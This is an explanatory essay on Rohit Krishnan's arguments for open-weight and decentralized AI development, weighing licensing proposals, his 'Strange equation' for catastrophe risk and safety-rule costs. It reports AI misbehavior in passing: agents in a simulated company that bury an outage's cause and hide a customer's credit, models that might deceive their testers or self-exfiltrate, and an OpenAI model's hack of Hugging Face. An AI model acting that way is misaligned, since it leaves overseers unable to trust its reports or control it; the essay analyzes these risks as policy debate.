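# Rohit Krishnan's case for open-source and decentralized AI development

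## Who Rohit Krishnan is and what the dispute is about

Rohit Krishnan is an engineer and economist who writes *Strange Loop Canon*, a newsletter on technology, business and economics. He argues there, and in columns for the online magazine Freethink, that predictions of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) go well beyond the evidence and make a poor basis for law. Together, the essays make a case for letting many organizations build AI, including those that give their models away, instead of a few companies with government permission. He accepts some regulations but objects to others.

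According to his Freethink contributor page, Rohit Krishnan ran a hedge fund and worked as a venture capitalist, and as of August 2026 he was chief product officer of Bodo, a data-software company. In the newsletter's introduction, he writes that he has also built startups and advised companies and "occasionally a government or two". He has some professional interest in openness too. In a March 2025 interview, MLOps Community's *The Unbearable Lightness of Data*, he discussed Bodo's move to open source, though the company does not make AI models of the kind in dispute.

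### Open, closed and decentralized

A trained language model is a file of billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and a fairly small program uses them to turn a question into an answer. Most of the argument over openness is about who gets a copy of the file.

Under closed access, nobody outside the company can download the model. When someone uses ChatGPT, for example, their words go to the servers of its maker, OpenAI, where the model runs and sends back an answer. Softcoded's *Open House*, an essay in a personal newsletter, compares this to renting, since the company can change the model, restrict it, raise the price or switch it off, and the customer can do little about it. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. A recent example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, as Stout (2026) recounts in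 *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Anyone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it (train it further on their own material), rename it, resell it, or run it on a machine with no internet connection.

Open-source AI, in the strict sense, requires more than open weights. Weights let people use and alter a model, but rebuilding it also takes the training data and training code. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, come with both. Even these may not satisfy a purist, because training a neural network in reasonable time takes graphics chips that need proprietary drivers and firmware, as a speaker from the volunteer project behind the Debian operating system points out in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 5*, a podcast. He says that if the volunteers cannot reproduce a network on their own infrastructure, any Debian software that includes it is not self-contained.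 Krishnan uses "open source" loosely, as most people do, and the Chinese models he describes that way are, strictly speaking, open-weight models.

Decentralization is separate from openness because it concerns how many independent organizations build AI, regardless of what they do with the weights. Five competing labs that all keep their weights secret are decentralized but not open. Development would be open but centralized if one lab published everything and nobody else could afford to train a model.

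A company can even use openness to limit competition. On October 1, 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in an email to the company's board that it release a model about as capable as its own GPT-3 that people could run on home computers, before a rival did. He reasoned in part that this would discourage rivals from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for newcomers to raise money. The email came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. It is evidence only of what one executive hoped an open release would do, but it is enough to show that openness and decentralization can conflict. In *Open-Access AI*, the law and computing scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) make the broader point that open weights are no panacea for democratization, innovation or accountability.

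Krishnan rarely separates open models from rival companies. He puts them in the same sentence when he writes about challengers to the big labs, and he seems to value both for keeping any one developer from getting far ahead. Much of his argument would still hold in a world of many closed labs. Other writers defend open weights more directly. For instance, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published in 2023 by the teaching and research group fast.ai, rests on the benefits of sharing the models themselves. It argues that broad participation lets people with more kinds of expertise find and counter threats, as it has in computer security, and that safety rules that centralize power could undo gains that openness brought.

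### The proposal to license AI

The alternative that Krishnan and fast.ai both had in mind was set out publicly on May 16, 2023, when a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. The witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023).

Altman asked for a new federal agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Its safety standards would focus on dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the US Food and Drug Administration's. Montgomery disagreed, and said IBM favored what it calls precision regulation, which puts rules on how AI is used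 in areas such as hiring, medicine and criminal justice rather than on the model itself. The newsletter Understanding AI reported these positions in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, its account of the hearing. The law firm Pillsbury names four senators, from both parties, who supported the idea of a federal AI agency.

To turn Altman's outline into a law, Congress would have had to decide which models need a license, what tests they must pass, who judges the results, and what happens to a developer who fails or later breaks the rules. Altman partly answered the first question. In *AI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Altman suggested a threshold based on the computing power used in training or, better still, on capability, so that the rule would not shut out new entrants or open-source models. GeekWire (2023) likewise reported that he wanted oversight to focus on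 the few companies able to train and deploy the largest models, including his own.

So the proposal was not, on its face, a ban on open models, but the exemption depended on open models staying behind closed ones. In 2023 they were well behind. At the end of July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison listed the week's events while introducing a podcast episode on open weights, and wrote that Kimi K3 showed such models standing "toe-to-toe" with the best proprietary ones (Willison 2026, *Oxide and Friends*). Stout is a little more cautious and puts the gap at perhaps quarters rather than years. Either way, a threshold that caught the leading closed models today would catch the leading open ones immediately or soon afterwards.

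A draft of the European Union's AI Act from May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, suggests what that could mean in practice. According to one interpretation, which Mowshowitz reprinted, if an American posted an unlicensed model on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and the model became available in Europe, both the American and GitHub would be liable. A volunteer has no compliance department, and a hosting site facing fines has a strong reason to remove models before checking whether they break the rules. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 was less strict and exempts open models from some of its requirements.

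In 2023, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski told Understanding AI that she was "a little perplexed" by Altman's licensing plan, which did not fit existing law. The newsletter also questioned whether testing would work, since an AI skilled at deceiving people might deceive its examiners too, and warned that licensing could cement the dominance of companies like Google and OpenAI. Others accused Altman of seeking a rule that would protect OpenAI from competition. The economist Eli Dourado, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that Altman was wrong on the merits but probably not selfish. Much of the dispute over licensing is about whether AI might kill everyone or take control of the future. Mowshowitz supported regulation, but said he would oppose it if he saw no such risk.

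The strongest reason for a license is that released weights cannot be recalled, which is true whatever anyone's motives are. A model might turn out, six months after release, to be of real help to someone designing a pathogen, one of the dangers Altman raised at the hearing. If the model is closed, its developer can patch it, suspend the accounts involved or shut it off. If it is open, copies sit on computers all over the world, some of them offline, and people may have trained the safeguards out of theirs. A regulator can revoke the developer's license, but the copies will still work. A government's last chance to do much about open weights is therefore before release, when it knows least about what the model will do.

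California's legislature faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models. The bill required developers to be able to perform a "full shutdown", though amendments limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer", as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University objected that the shutdown requirement would "shackle open-source development", since few people would build on a model that someone else might have to disable. Limiting the duties to models under the developer's control was sensible, because developers can't shut down copies of open weights that other people hold, but it left the bill weakest where a mistaken release can't be undone.

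Still, irreversibility makes a mistaken release worse without showing that a given release is a mistake. Whether it is depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and the models already in circulation. Permanence also has a benefit, because a hospital or security team that downloads a model keeps it whatever happens to the company that made it.

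### What Krishnan has written

On open weights as such, there is surprisingly little. None of the ten favorite essays that Krishnan recommends to new readers deals with them, and a search for a *Strange Loop Canon* essay devoted to the subject found none. The closest thing by title is a segment of a podcast from February 2024 about his book, *Building God: Demystifying AI for Decision Makers*. The show notes in Metacast's *Rohit Krishnan — Demystifying AI (EP. 201)* (2024) list "Open Source, Closed Source & Big Brother" right after "Regulating AI". The case therefore has to come from essays on neighboring subjects, most of which carry no date but mention events that place them roughly:

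- In *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, from around the turn of 2022–23, Krishnan multiplies together the conditions that an AI catastrophe would require, one of them being that the dangerous system has no rivals of its own kind.
- In *4 dangers of artificial intelligence* (2023) he sorts AI's problems by type and by how soon they might arrive, and calls regulation "the perfect moat" for established companies.
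- *To fear AI is to fear Newton and Einstein* (2023) is his statement of the benefits, chiefly relief from drudgery and an end to scientific stagnation.
- On September 29, 2024, the day California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Krishnan urged lawmakers to be "minimally restrictive" and to regulate harmful uses instead of model size.
- In *Governing AGI*, from the second half of 2025, he reviews earlier American attempts to control technology and names concentrated power as the central problem of governing AI.
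- *The AI vibe shift*, which he wrote after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, makes the point that powerful models have spread widely and the predicted disasters have not followed.
- In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, from late 2025, he answers the blogger Scott Alexander on the cost of safety rules, and accepts several of them: transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers, adversarial testing before release and, probably, embargoes on chips.

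Krishnan discusses open models explicitly in *4 dangers*, *Governing AGI* and *The AI vibe shift*, for a few sentences each. In *4 dangers*, he places open source and many competitors "at most a year or two behind" the leaders. This was both a description and a forecast, and it has held up well. In *The AI vibe shift*, he says that open models have passed 10^26 operations of training computation, a level that policymakers had treated as a mark of danger. He doesn't name those models, and the figure he gives for the companies he does name (ByteDance, Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek) is 10^25, ten times lower. In *Governing AGI*, he asks how far a model's creator should be protected from liability for what the model does, and how that protection would apply to creators of open-source models. He answers neither question, which matters because liability is one of the main alternatives to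 licensing.

In a March 2025 interview with MLOps Community, Krishnan was enthusiastic about R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because it was the first reasoning model whose full chain of thought users could read. He wanted to be able to stop such a model partway and redirect it. This is an argument for a kind of openness, but a closed lab could also choose to show its model's reasoning. His Freethink column on DeepSeek is more relevant to decentralization. In Freethink's summary, the company proved that world-class AI does not require vast capital and cutting-edge chips. If so, more developers could build such models than the senators of 2023 had reason to think, and a license meant for a handful of companies would have to cover many more.

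Krishnan and the advocates of licensing disagree about three things. The first is whether many developers are safer than few. Krishnan expects competing systems to hold each other in check, whereas someone worried about irreversible mistakes thinks each new developer adds another chance of making one. The second is how much rules cost. Alexander puts the burden at 1 or 2 percent of the cost of training, and Krishnan thinks that figure misses most of it. The third is whether limits on release can work when many of the strongest open models come from China, where American licenses don't apply. According to Stout, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House official Michael Kratsios had accused its developer, Moonshot, of evading detection to copy a rival's capabilities, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions were possible. Sanctions could hurt Moonshot but could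 not recall the copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

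## Whether many developers are safer than a few

Krishnan's argument about rivals comes from an equation. In 1961 the astrophysicist Frank Drake estimated how many detectable civilizations the galaxy holds by multiplying together the things one would need, such as a star with planets and a planet that can support life. Krishnan did the same for a catastrophic AI and called the result the Strange equation:

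Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

Each letter is the probability of one condition:

- I: the system has real intelligence.
- A1: it is agentic, meaning that it has goals of its own and acts on them.
- A2: it can act successfully in the world, which takes an accurate picture of how the world works.
- U1: people cannot control it.
- U2: it is unique, with no competitors of its own kind.
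- A3: its morality is alien to human morality.
- S: it can improve itself.
- D: it can deceive people, who would otherwise see the danger and switch it off.
- F: it develops too fast for people to test and correct it.

Krishnan filled in his own figures, got a result well below most other estimates, and invited readers to try theirs. The result depends heavily on the inputs. As an illustration, nine factors of 0.5 multiply to 0.2%, while nine factors of 0.9 multiply to 39%, so two people could agree on the equation and still differ by a factor of about 200. Krishnan began the essay thinking that safety concerns seemed silly, but writes that listing the variables made him "vastly more sympathetic" to people who have those concerns.

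### Multiplying nine probabilities

Multiplying the conditions' probabilities works only if the conditions are independent, meaning that learning that one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. Krishnan assumes independence because an AI could be deceptive without being uncontrollable, or improve itself without doing so fast. But conditions that can occur separately can still be correlated. Some tall people weigh little, for example, but taller people tend to weigh more. Similarly, an AI that plans well enough to fool its developers is probably also harder to control.

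Krishnan grants some of this. He cites a lesson from finance, that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", and says the equation is for AI smart enough to worry about, not godlike AI. He thinks people can allow for ordinary links between the factors as they fill in the numbers, by asking how likely a system is to be uncontrollable given that it has human-level intelligence.

That is the correct way to handle dependent events, but it can change the answer greatly. If real intelligence has a probability of 0.5 and each later condition has a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones hold, the combined probability is 22%, compared with 0.2% for nine independent coin flips.

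A commenter on the Manifold prediction market *Which "Scary AI Equation" will become the most well-known equivalent* raised a different objection, calling posts like Krishnan's "terrible" because a catastrophe does not need every condition on the list. For example, an uncontrollable AI might do enormous harm without improving itself. Critics call this the multi-stage fallacy, in which splitting an event into enough supposedly necessary stages makes almost anything look improbable. Krishnan says he is not very worried about it. He thinks folding everything into one big factor is worse, because then people are just guessing at the final event. He is right that separate factors are easier to argue about, but this doesn't help if some of them are unnecessary.

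Even a well-chosen list of factors can mislead when people are very unsure of the probabilities. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasts, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and warned that averages mislead when the probabilities could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose there is an even chance that all nine factors are 0.9 or that all nine are 0.1. Each factor then averages 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives a risk of 0.2%. Multiplying the factors in each case first, then averaging the two results, gives about 19%.

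### Competition as a check

Uniqueness is the factor that bears on how many developers there should be. Krishnan argues from history. Humanity is unique, he writes, but individual humans are not, "and that's been our salvation". When somebody turns dangerous, others with similar abilities can resist. He calls this contest between agents "the closest we've come to finding a smooth path out". He acknowledges the objection that several powerful AIs might coordinate, but for now he regards that as speculative fiction.

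In the Strange equation, though, if an AI is certain to have rivals, the uniqueness factor (U2) is zero and so is the total, whatever the other eight factors are. Krishnan's historical argument is more modest, since competition can help without always working. A fairer equation would add the risk that remains when the AI has rivals. If the other eight factors are 0.9 each (43% together) and the chance of uniqueness is 10%, the Strange equation gives 4.3%. If competition fails to stop the dangerous system a quarter of the time, adding that risk raises the total to 14%, most of it from worlds with several such systems.

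Competition can protect against a dangerous system only if rivals notice it and have both a reason and the means to stop it. Krishnan's own recent experiments are not very encouraging about whether they would notice. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated service company run by five AI agents during an outage at an important customer. The agents handled operations, finance, customer relations, engineering, and risk and compliance. Each described the cause in terms that suited its own job, and the next agent worked from that description, so the real cause gradually dropped out of the company's records. In the fifth round, all five received decisive evidence of what had happened, but none corrected the record, and the billing system ended up hiding that the customer was due a review and a credit. A single agent given the same scenario did not make this mistake.

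These agents were colleagues with separate duties, not rival systems owned by rival companies. Krishnan also tried several scenarios in which the agents behaved well before he found one in which they didn't. Still, the worry appears elsewhere. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, on Anthropic's research blog, that agents with good individual training can misbehave as a group. Krishnan (2026) describes AI agents in *Homo Agenticus* as "much less differentiated than humans" and too pliable to make good judges or auditors.

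Krishnan argues that agents, much like firms, need inspections, approvals and trusted records. He doesn't conclude that one central system should run everything. Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods* similarly argues that relying on a single model concentrates risk, and that a company does not depend only on its employees being good. This position is reasonable but weaker than the one in the Strange equation. The simulated company's risk and compliance agent went along with the others.

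### From many developers to open weights

Even if competition does work, several closed labs are already enough to provide it, so the argument supports breaking up a monopoly at least as well as it supports publishing weights. Open weights let many more people run and alter a strong model, which helps if the main danger is one organization becoming too powerful, but hurts if the main danger is that any one of those people might make a terrible mistake.

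The second danger grows with the number of actors. If each of *n* actors independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% for five actors and 63% for a hundred. For a hundred actors to be as safe as five, each one's risk would have to be about twenty times lower, or 0.05%. Alternatively, the larger group could strengthen defenses until one actor's failure was no longer a disaster for everybody, which is roughly what fast.ai expects from broad participation.

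The 1% is only an assumption. If each actor's risk is one in 100,000, a hundred actors produce a total risk of 0.1%. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, objects to the habit of giving unprecedented catastrophes at least a 1% chance because smaller ones have happened. This objection is a good reason not to treat 63% as a forecast, but the total risk still rises with each new actor unless defenses improve too.

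The hundred actors may also not be very independent. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. That is a lot of experimentation, but it all builds on three families of models, and a flaw in an original model can pass to its derivatives. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, hopes that a variety of models will prevent "degeneration into a single mode of thinking". But Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that if Chinese labs trained their open models on the outputs of closed ones, as their accusers say, the open models are largely free-riding on work that the closed labs paid for. They may also have picked up some of the closed models' faults.

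If all hundred actors had exactly the same flaw, the chance of a disaster would drop from 63% back to 1%, since they would all fail or none would. But if they did all fail, no sound system would be left to check the others. Mutual checking depends on differences between models, and the number of developers is a poor measure of how much the models differ.

The case for a few developers has serious problems too. Scott Alexander, the blogger whom Krishnan answers on safety costs, wants to keep open a "plan C" in which careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use the lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful companies were about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the openly nationalist version of the race, in which the good guys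 must accelerate before the bad guys arrive. He thinks it natural to want AI shared among all humanity if it will be about as important as the industrial revolution, but he finds it hard to see why people who believe it might destroy the world within three years are building it at full speed. He claims only medium confidence. His objection is a strong one against trusting a few labs, though somebody who accepted it might conclude that nobody should build such a system.

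### Learning by using and repairing

Krishnan's other main argument is that people can't make a technology safe before they use it. He writes that nobody could have solved social media's problems before it existed, or made people safe online before internet use soared. The harms depended on what millions of users did. For AI, he sees almost no chance of success without "direct iterative messing about with the tools as they're built". In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as "Rohit is a Strange Loop", he adds that ordinary software developers already test their products, look for anomalies and fix them.

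Krishnan's column on the "vibe shift" adds an economic reason to expect repairs. "We make tech safe as we build it," he writes, because otherwise nobody would use it. His example is a car that occasionally blows up or turns right when the driver wants to go left.

The car is a good example because the driver is the one who gets hurt. But someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers has no reason to stop using it. Social media supports Krishnan's case less well than he suggests, because people kept using it despite what he calls its horrors. Learning from mistakes also requires that people can survive and correct them, and someone worried about an irreversible catastrophe doubts that they can.

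Learning through use doesn't require open weights either, since a closed lab can watch how people use its model and correct it for everyone at once. Open weights also let outsiders learn about the model. AI Frontiers points out that auditors and regulators who have the weights can look for concealed failures, such as a tendency to put backdoors in code, before anyone relies on the model. Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own.

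Outsiders who study a closed lab depend on its permission. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published its findings on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them against that evidence. Publishing the weights would have solved only part of this, because a company's research speed also depends on its staff, computers and methods.

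### Marginal risk and the Mythos Preview release

In August 2025 AI Frontiers found little evidence that open models were materially increasing the risk of catastrophe. Even the best models of the time gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", and other safeguards still worked. Banks can block payments, for instance, and suppliers of synthetic biology services can refuse orders. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it released an open model, GPT-OSS, that month. It approved the release partly because GPT-OSS was less capable than closed models, including GPT-5, which it released two days later.

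The same commentary accepts that users can remove the safeguards from open models, sometimes easily, and that the access controls at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably reduce risk. It would accept mandatory outside evaluation before release, which is close to the adversarial testing that Krishnan accepts. For some harms, the evidence is mostly about access to models. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, for example, says that open releases by Meta and DeepSeek make influence campaigns easier to mount. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many campaigns would have failed without those releases.

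In computer security, "negligible" soon became hard to defend. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to an article reproduced by DebateUS, even non-experts could use the model to find and exploit security holes in all the major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic restricted access to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. OpenAI also restricted a security version of GPT-5.5, but put more emphasis on getting it to many defenders quickly.

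If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day. The defenders' head start is the best recent example of something that a closed developer can provide and that the competition Krishnan relies on does not. An open developer could also brief defenders before publishing, but would have only one chance to get the timing right. Choosing who goes first also means that a small software project outside the selected group has to wait. The head start lasts only until somebody releases an open model of similar strength. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point about new AI capabilities generally in *AI #197*, arguing that some might have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

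A developer's own model can cause harm even when its weights are closed. In July 2026 Artzi listed an OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, among the events that had made the debate more urgent. Hugging Face knew which company to approach for a settlement. If an altered copy of an open model had done the hacking, it would have been harder to find someone to hold responsible.

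### Self-improvement and the "vibe shift"

Many people who want only a few developers expect AI to start improving itself, at first slowly and then very fast. Krishnan included this in the Strange equation, as S and F, but gave it little weight by the time of the vibe-shift column. He recalls there that two years earlier, people feared even a small improvement could set off a runaway cascade. He answers that people adopt technology at human speeds, that companies have no ready-made gaps for AI to fill, and that energy, materials and coordination limit any growth. Cost also matters when the next data center needs ten times the investment for a linear gain in performance. Krishnan thought GPT-5 was amazing, but he wrote that AI was "even beginning to feel like regular IT", and he saw the model's cool reception and companies' trouble putting AI to use as signs that opinion was moving his way.

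Krishnan also cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned in 1955 that by 1980 the explosive power available would make the globe "dangerously small". No catastrophe followed, and Krishnan makes a fair point that a logical argument for doom can be wrong. But only a few governments have had nuclear weapons, so this is an odd precedent for letting everyone have a powerful technology.

The column's economic argument has held up poorly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, and lower is better. METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Someone who expected steadily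 diminishing returns should have expected the decline to slow.

AI may not have caused the change, however. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of human research at once. The timing fits this explanation, but gw does not claim to have proved it. Two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, also stayed on trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December that this might be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

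In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds something similar in the ECI records of individual companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. One doubling each, at different times, could mean that Anthropic was later to benefit from large-scale training in reasoning. If AI were already driving a runaway loop, one might expect a company to speed up repeatedly. METR's study of Anthropic is inconclusive because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. There is good evidence that progress sped up in 2026, but no clear evidence yet that self-improvement caused it.

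If self-improvement takes hold, it could undo the competition that Krishnan relies on. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, and AI makes its research seven times faster before the other lab reaches the same point. In six months, the leader would then do as much research as it used to do in three and a half years. Its system would be nearly unique, even though the race began with many rivals. In the Strange equation, high values of S and F therefore also raise U2, so multiplying them as independent factors understates the risk.

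Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, wants many organizations to be able to pursue recursive self-improvement, so that no single lab gets far ahead. In June 2026 he complained that Anthropic had said it would sabotage others who tried it, and that this would widen the imbalance of power. He argued that people should "open it up and democratize it as much as possible", in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that because researchers are still uncertain about alignment, the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Howard's plan would make it harder for one lab to get far ahead, but every organization that tried self-improvement would need someone to oversee it.

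## What safety rules cost developers

In late 2025, Krishnan and Scott Alexander disagreed about how much money and time safety rules cost AI developers. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers rules like those in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. Under these rules, the largest AI companies must publish how their models should behave and how they manage risks, and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. They must also test whether a model could help to cause mass deaths, and tell the government if it could.

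Alexander started with two nonprofits that already do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, and put their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for one of them to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that most of the expense would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, which he expected to be outside audits and chips that report their location. He reckoned that if American companies could train a model ten times bigger than China's best before the rules, they could train one about 9.8 times bigger afterwards.

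Krishnan agreed with most of this but not with the conclusion. He wrote that the 1–2% figure holds only if safety work is "strictly separable" from everything else a company does, and he thinks it never is. Extra reviews and approvals slow down people who have nothing to do with safety, an effect he calls coordination friction. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. He says the strain they put on the business is far greater than their share of the staff. He also doubts that the very young researchers labs compete for would want more compliance work.

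Alexander replied under Krishnan's essay that this counted the same cost twice. He said coordination friction was just another name for complexity, staff and delay, which he had already covered by multiplying by ten. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he meant a structural limit on speed, and he accepted 1–2% as an insider's estimate of the extra cost.

Alexander is right that his figure already includes delay. But Krishnan's distinction matters, because a company can cover a 1% tax on a $25 billion training run by spending another $250 million, though it may not be able to recover a month spent waiting for a signature. Alexander says a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If computing power grows at a steady rate, falling from 10 times to 9.8 times would shorten that lead by only three to six days. He says he could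 be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a 10% cost would shorten it by only about two to four weeks. Neither writer measured the delay, but if the rules held up every leading model by a few months, Alexander's estimate would be much too low.

The Facebook example makes it plausible that a department's effect can exceed its payroll, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, or whether a law like SB 53 would produce a department like that. Krishnan told a reader that he had "triangulated" the 2,000 from about 500 attorneys in 2018 and later growth, and that it includes people who aren't attorneys. A bigger problem is that a share of staff doesn't measure speed. Corporate lawyers also handle contracts, lawsuits and acquisitions, which Facebook would have without any safety law, and nobody can observe the same company without its lawyers. Krishnan points out that Facebook presumably thinks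 they prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown.

### The regulatory ratchet

Krishnan also expects safety rules to grow over time. He cites financial regulation after 2008, aviation regulation after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the US Food and Drug Administration as cases in which common-sense guardrails created a regulatory apparatus that then expanded. Because of this regulatory ratchet, he wants lawmakers to choose rules carefully at the start.

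Alexander accepts that activists begin with small requests and move on to larger ones. But he uses aviation to argue that governments overreact after a catastrophe, so a small rule that makes a catastrophe less likely may prevent a much bigger rule later. Two of Krishnan's three examples did follow disasters, which fits Alexander's argument at least as well as Krishnan's.

American AI laws have not ratcheted upward so far. California adopted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. New York enacted the RAISE Act on December 19, but Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on an amendment, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which tracks the state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. However, these laws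 are very new, and any ratcheting would happen after they passed.

Krishnan also complains that the states are pursuing unrelated aims. Among the measures he listed in late 2025, Colorado's AI Act concerns discrimination by algorithms, Washington's HB 1205 covers deepfakes, California's AB 2013 deals with the disclosure of training data, and Utah's SB 332 addresses chatbots that don't tell people they are chatbots. He finds many such ideas sensible on their own, but developers have to comply with each in a different way.

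Alexander dislikes the Colorado law too. It requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess their systems every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks this would scare small organizations away from AI. But he points out that people worried about hostile superintelligence aren't asking schools for yearly assessments, so the burden of Colorado's law is poor evidence of SB 53's.

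Colorado's law is also an awkward example for Krishnan because it regulates uses, and in 2024 he had urged California to regulate harmful uses instead of model size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such laws are often much more onerous than laws about models, because they deter customers. They also object to compute thresholds. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, the usual threshold. They would instead regulate the five to ten American companies at the frontier, perhaps identifying them by yearly spending on AI research. This would spare users and small developers, but it would miss a small developer who released something dangerous.

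Krishnan accepts rules on transparency, whistleblower protection and testing before release, though he isn't sure what whistleblowers would report. These rules cover most of what Alexander was defending. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the main bills of 2025 in California, New York and Michigan would all require major developers to publish their safety and security protocols, and leading companies were already publishing some of this. Krishnan writes that most current proposals don't yet seem likely to turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI". He objects more to vague rules and to whatever rules follow the first ones.

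### 1,024 possible futures

To show how many things the answer depends on, Krishnan picked five dimensions of the future: how fast AI takes off, how hard it is to align with human intentions, how many developers have the strongest systems, how much rules slow them down, and how soon China catches up. He gave each dimension four levels, which makes 1,024 possible worlds. He then asked Anthropic's model Claude to choose probabilities for them and simulate the results.

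Krishnan says he isn't suggesting that the output is accurate, and it isn't evidence of how likely any of these futures is. The weights were Claude's guesses, and nobody has data on how often such worlds occur. The number of worlds depends on the number of levels, so five levels instead of four would have given 3,125 worlds. Krishnan adds that there could be a dozen more dimensions and a change in one might affect another.

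The decision tree he drew up with Claude's help is more useful, because it shows where he and Alexander disagree. On one branch, AI begins to improve itself, the race with China is close, and rules noticeably slow American labs. The tree labels this outcome a disaster. On another branch, America keeps its advantage in computing power and the rules are "basically free".

Alexander's main objection to the simulation was that it counted worlds without weighing the harm in each, so a world in which rules slow America by 1–2% could cancel out one in which the absence of rules kills everyone. If all 1,024 worlds are equally likely, and rules do one unit of harm in 1,023 of them but prevent a loss of 10,000 units in the last, then overall they prevent almost ten times as much harm as they cause. Alexander thinks regulation is probably neutral or harmful in most worlds, but he supports it because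 of the others. He uses the phrase "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller" to describe giving up regulation for a small gain in speed.

Krishnan replied that this is true only in some worlds, and that he doubts the proposed rules would do much to prevent extinction even there. That doubt is his best answer, because a huge benefit can't justify a rule that doesn't make it more likely. He also sees a second enormous loss, because if AI becomes godlike, losing the race "is forever". But some rules are useful before anyone knows how large the danger is. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers find out. That is also the best reason for the transparency Krishnan accepts.

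### Amodei's waiting period

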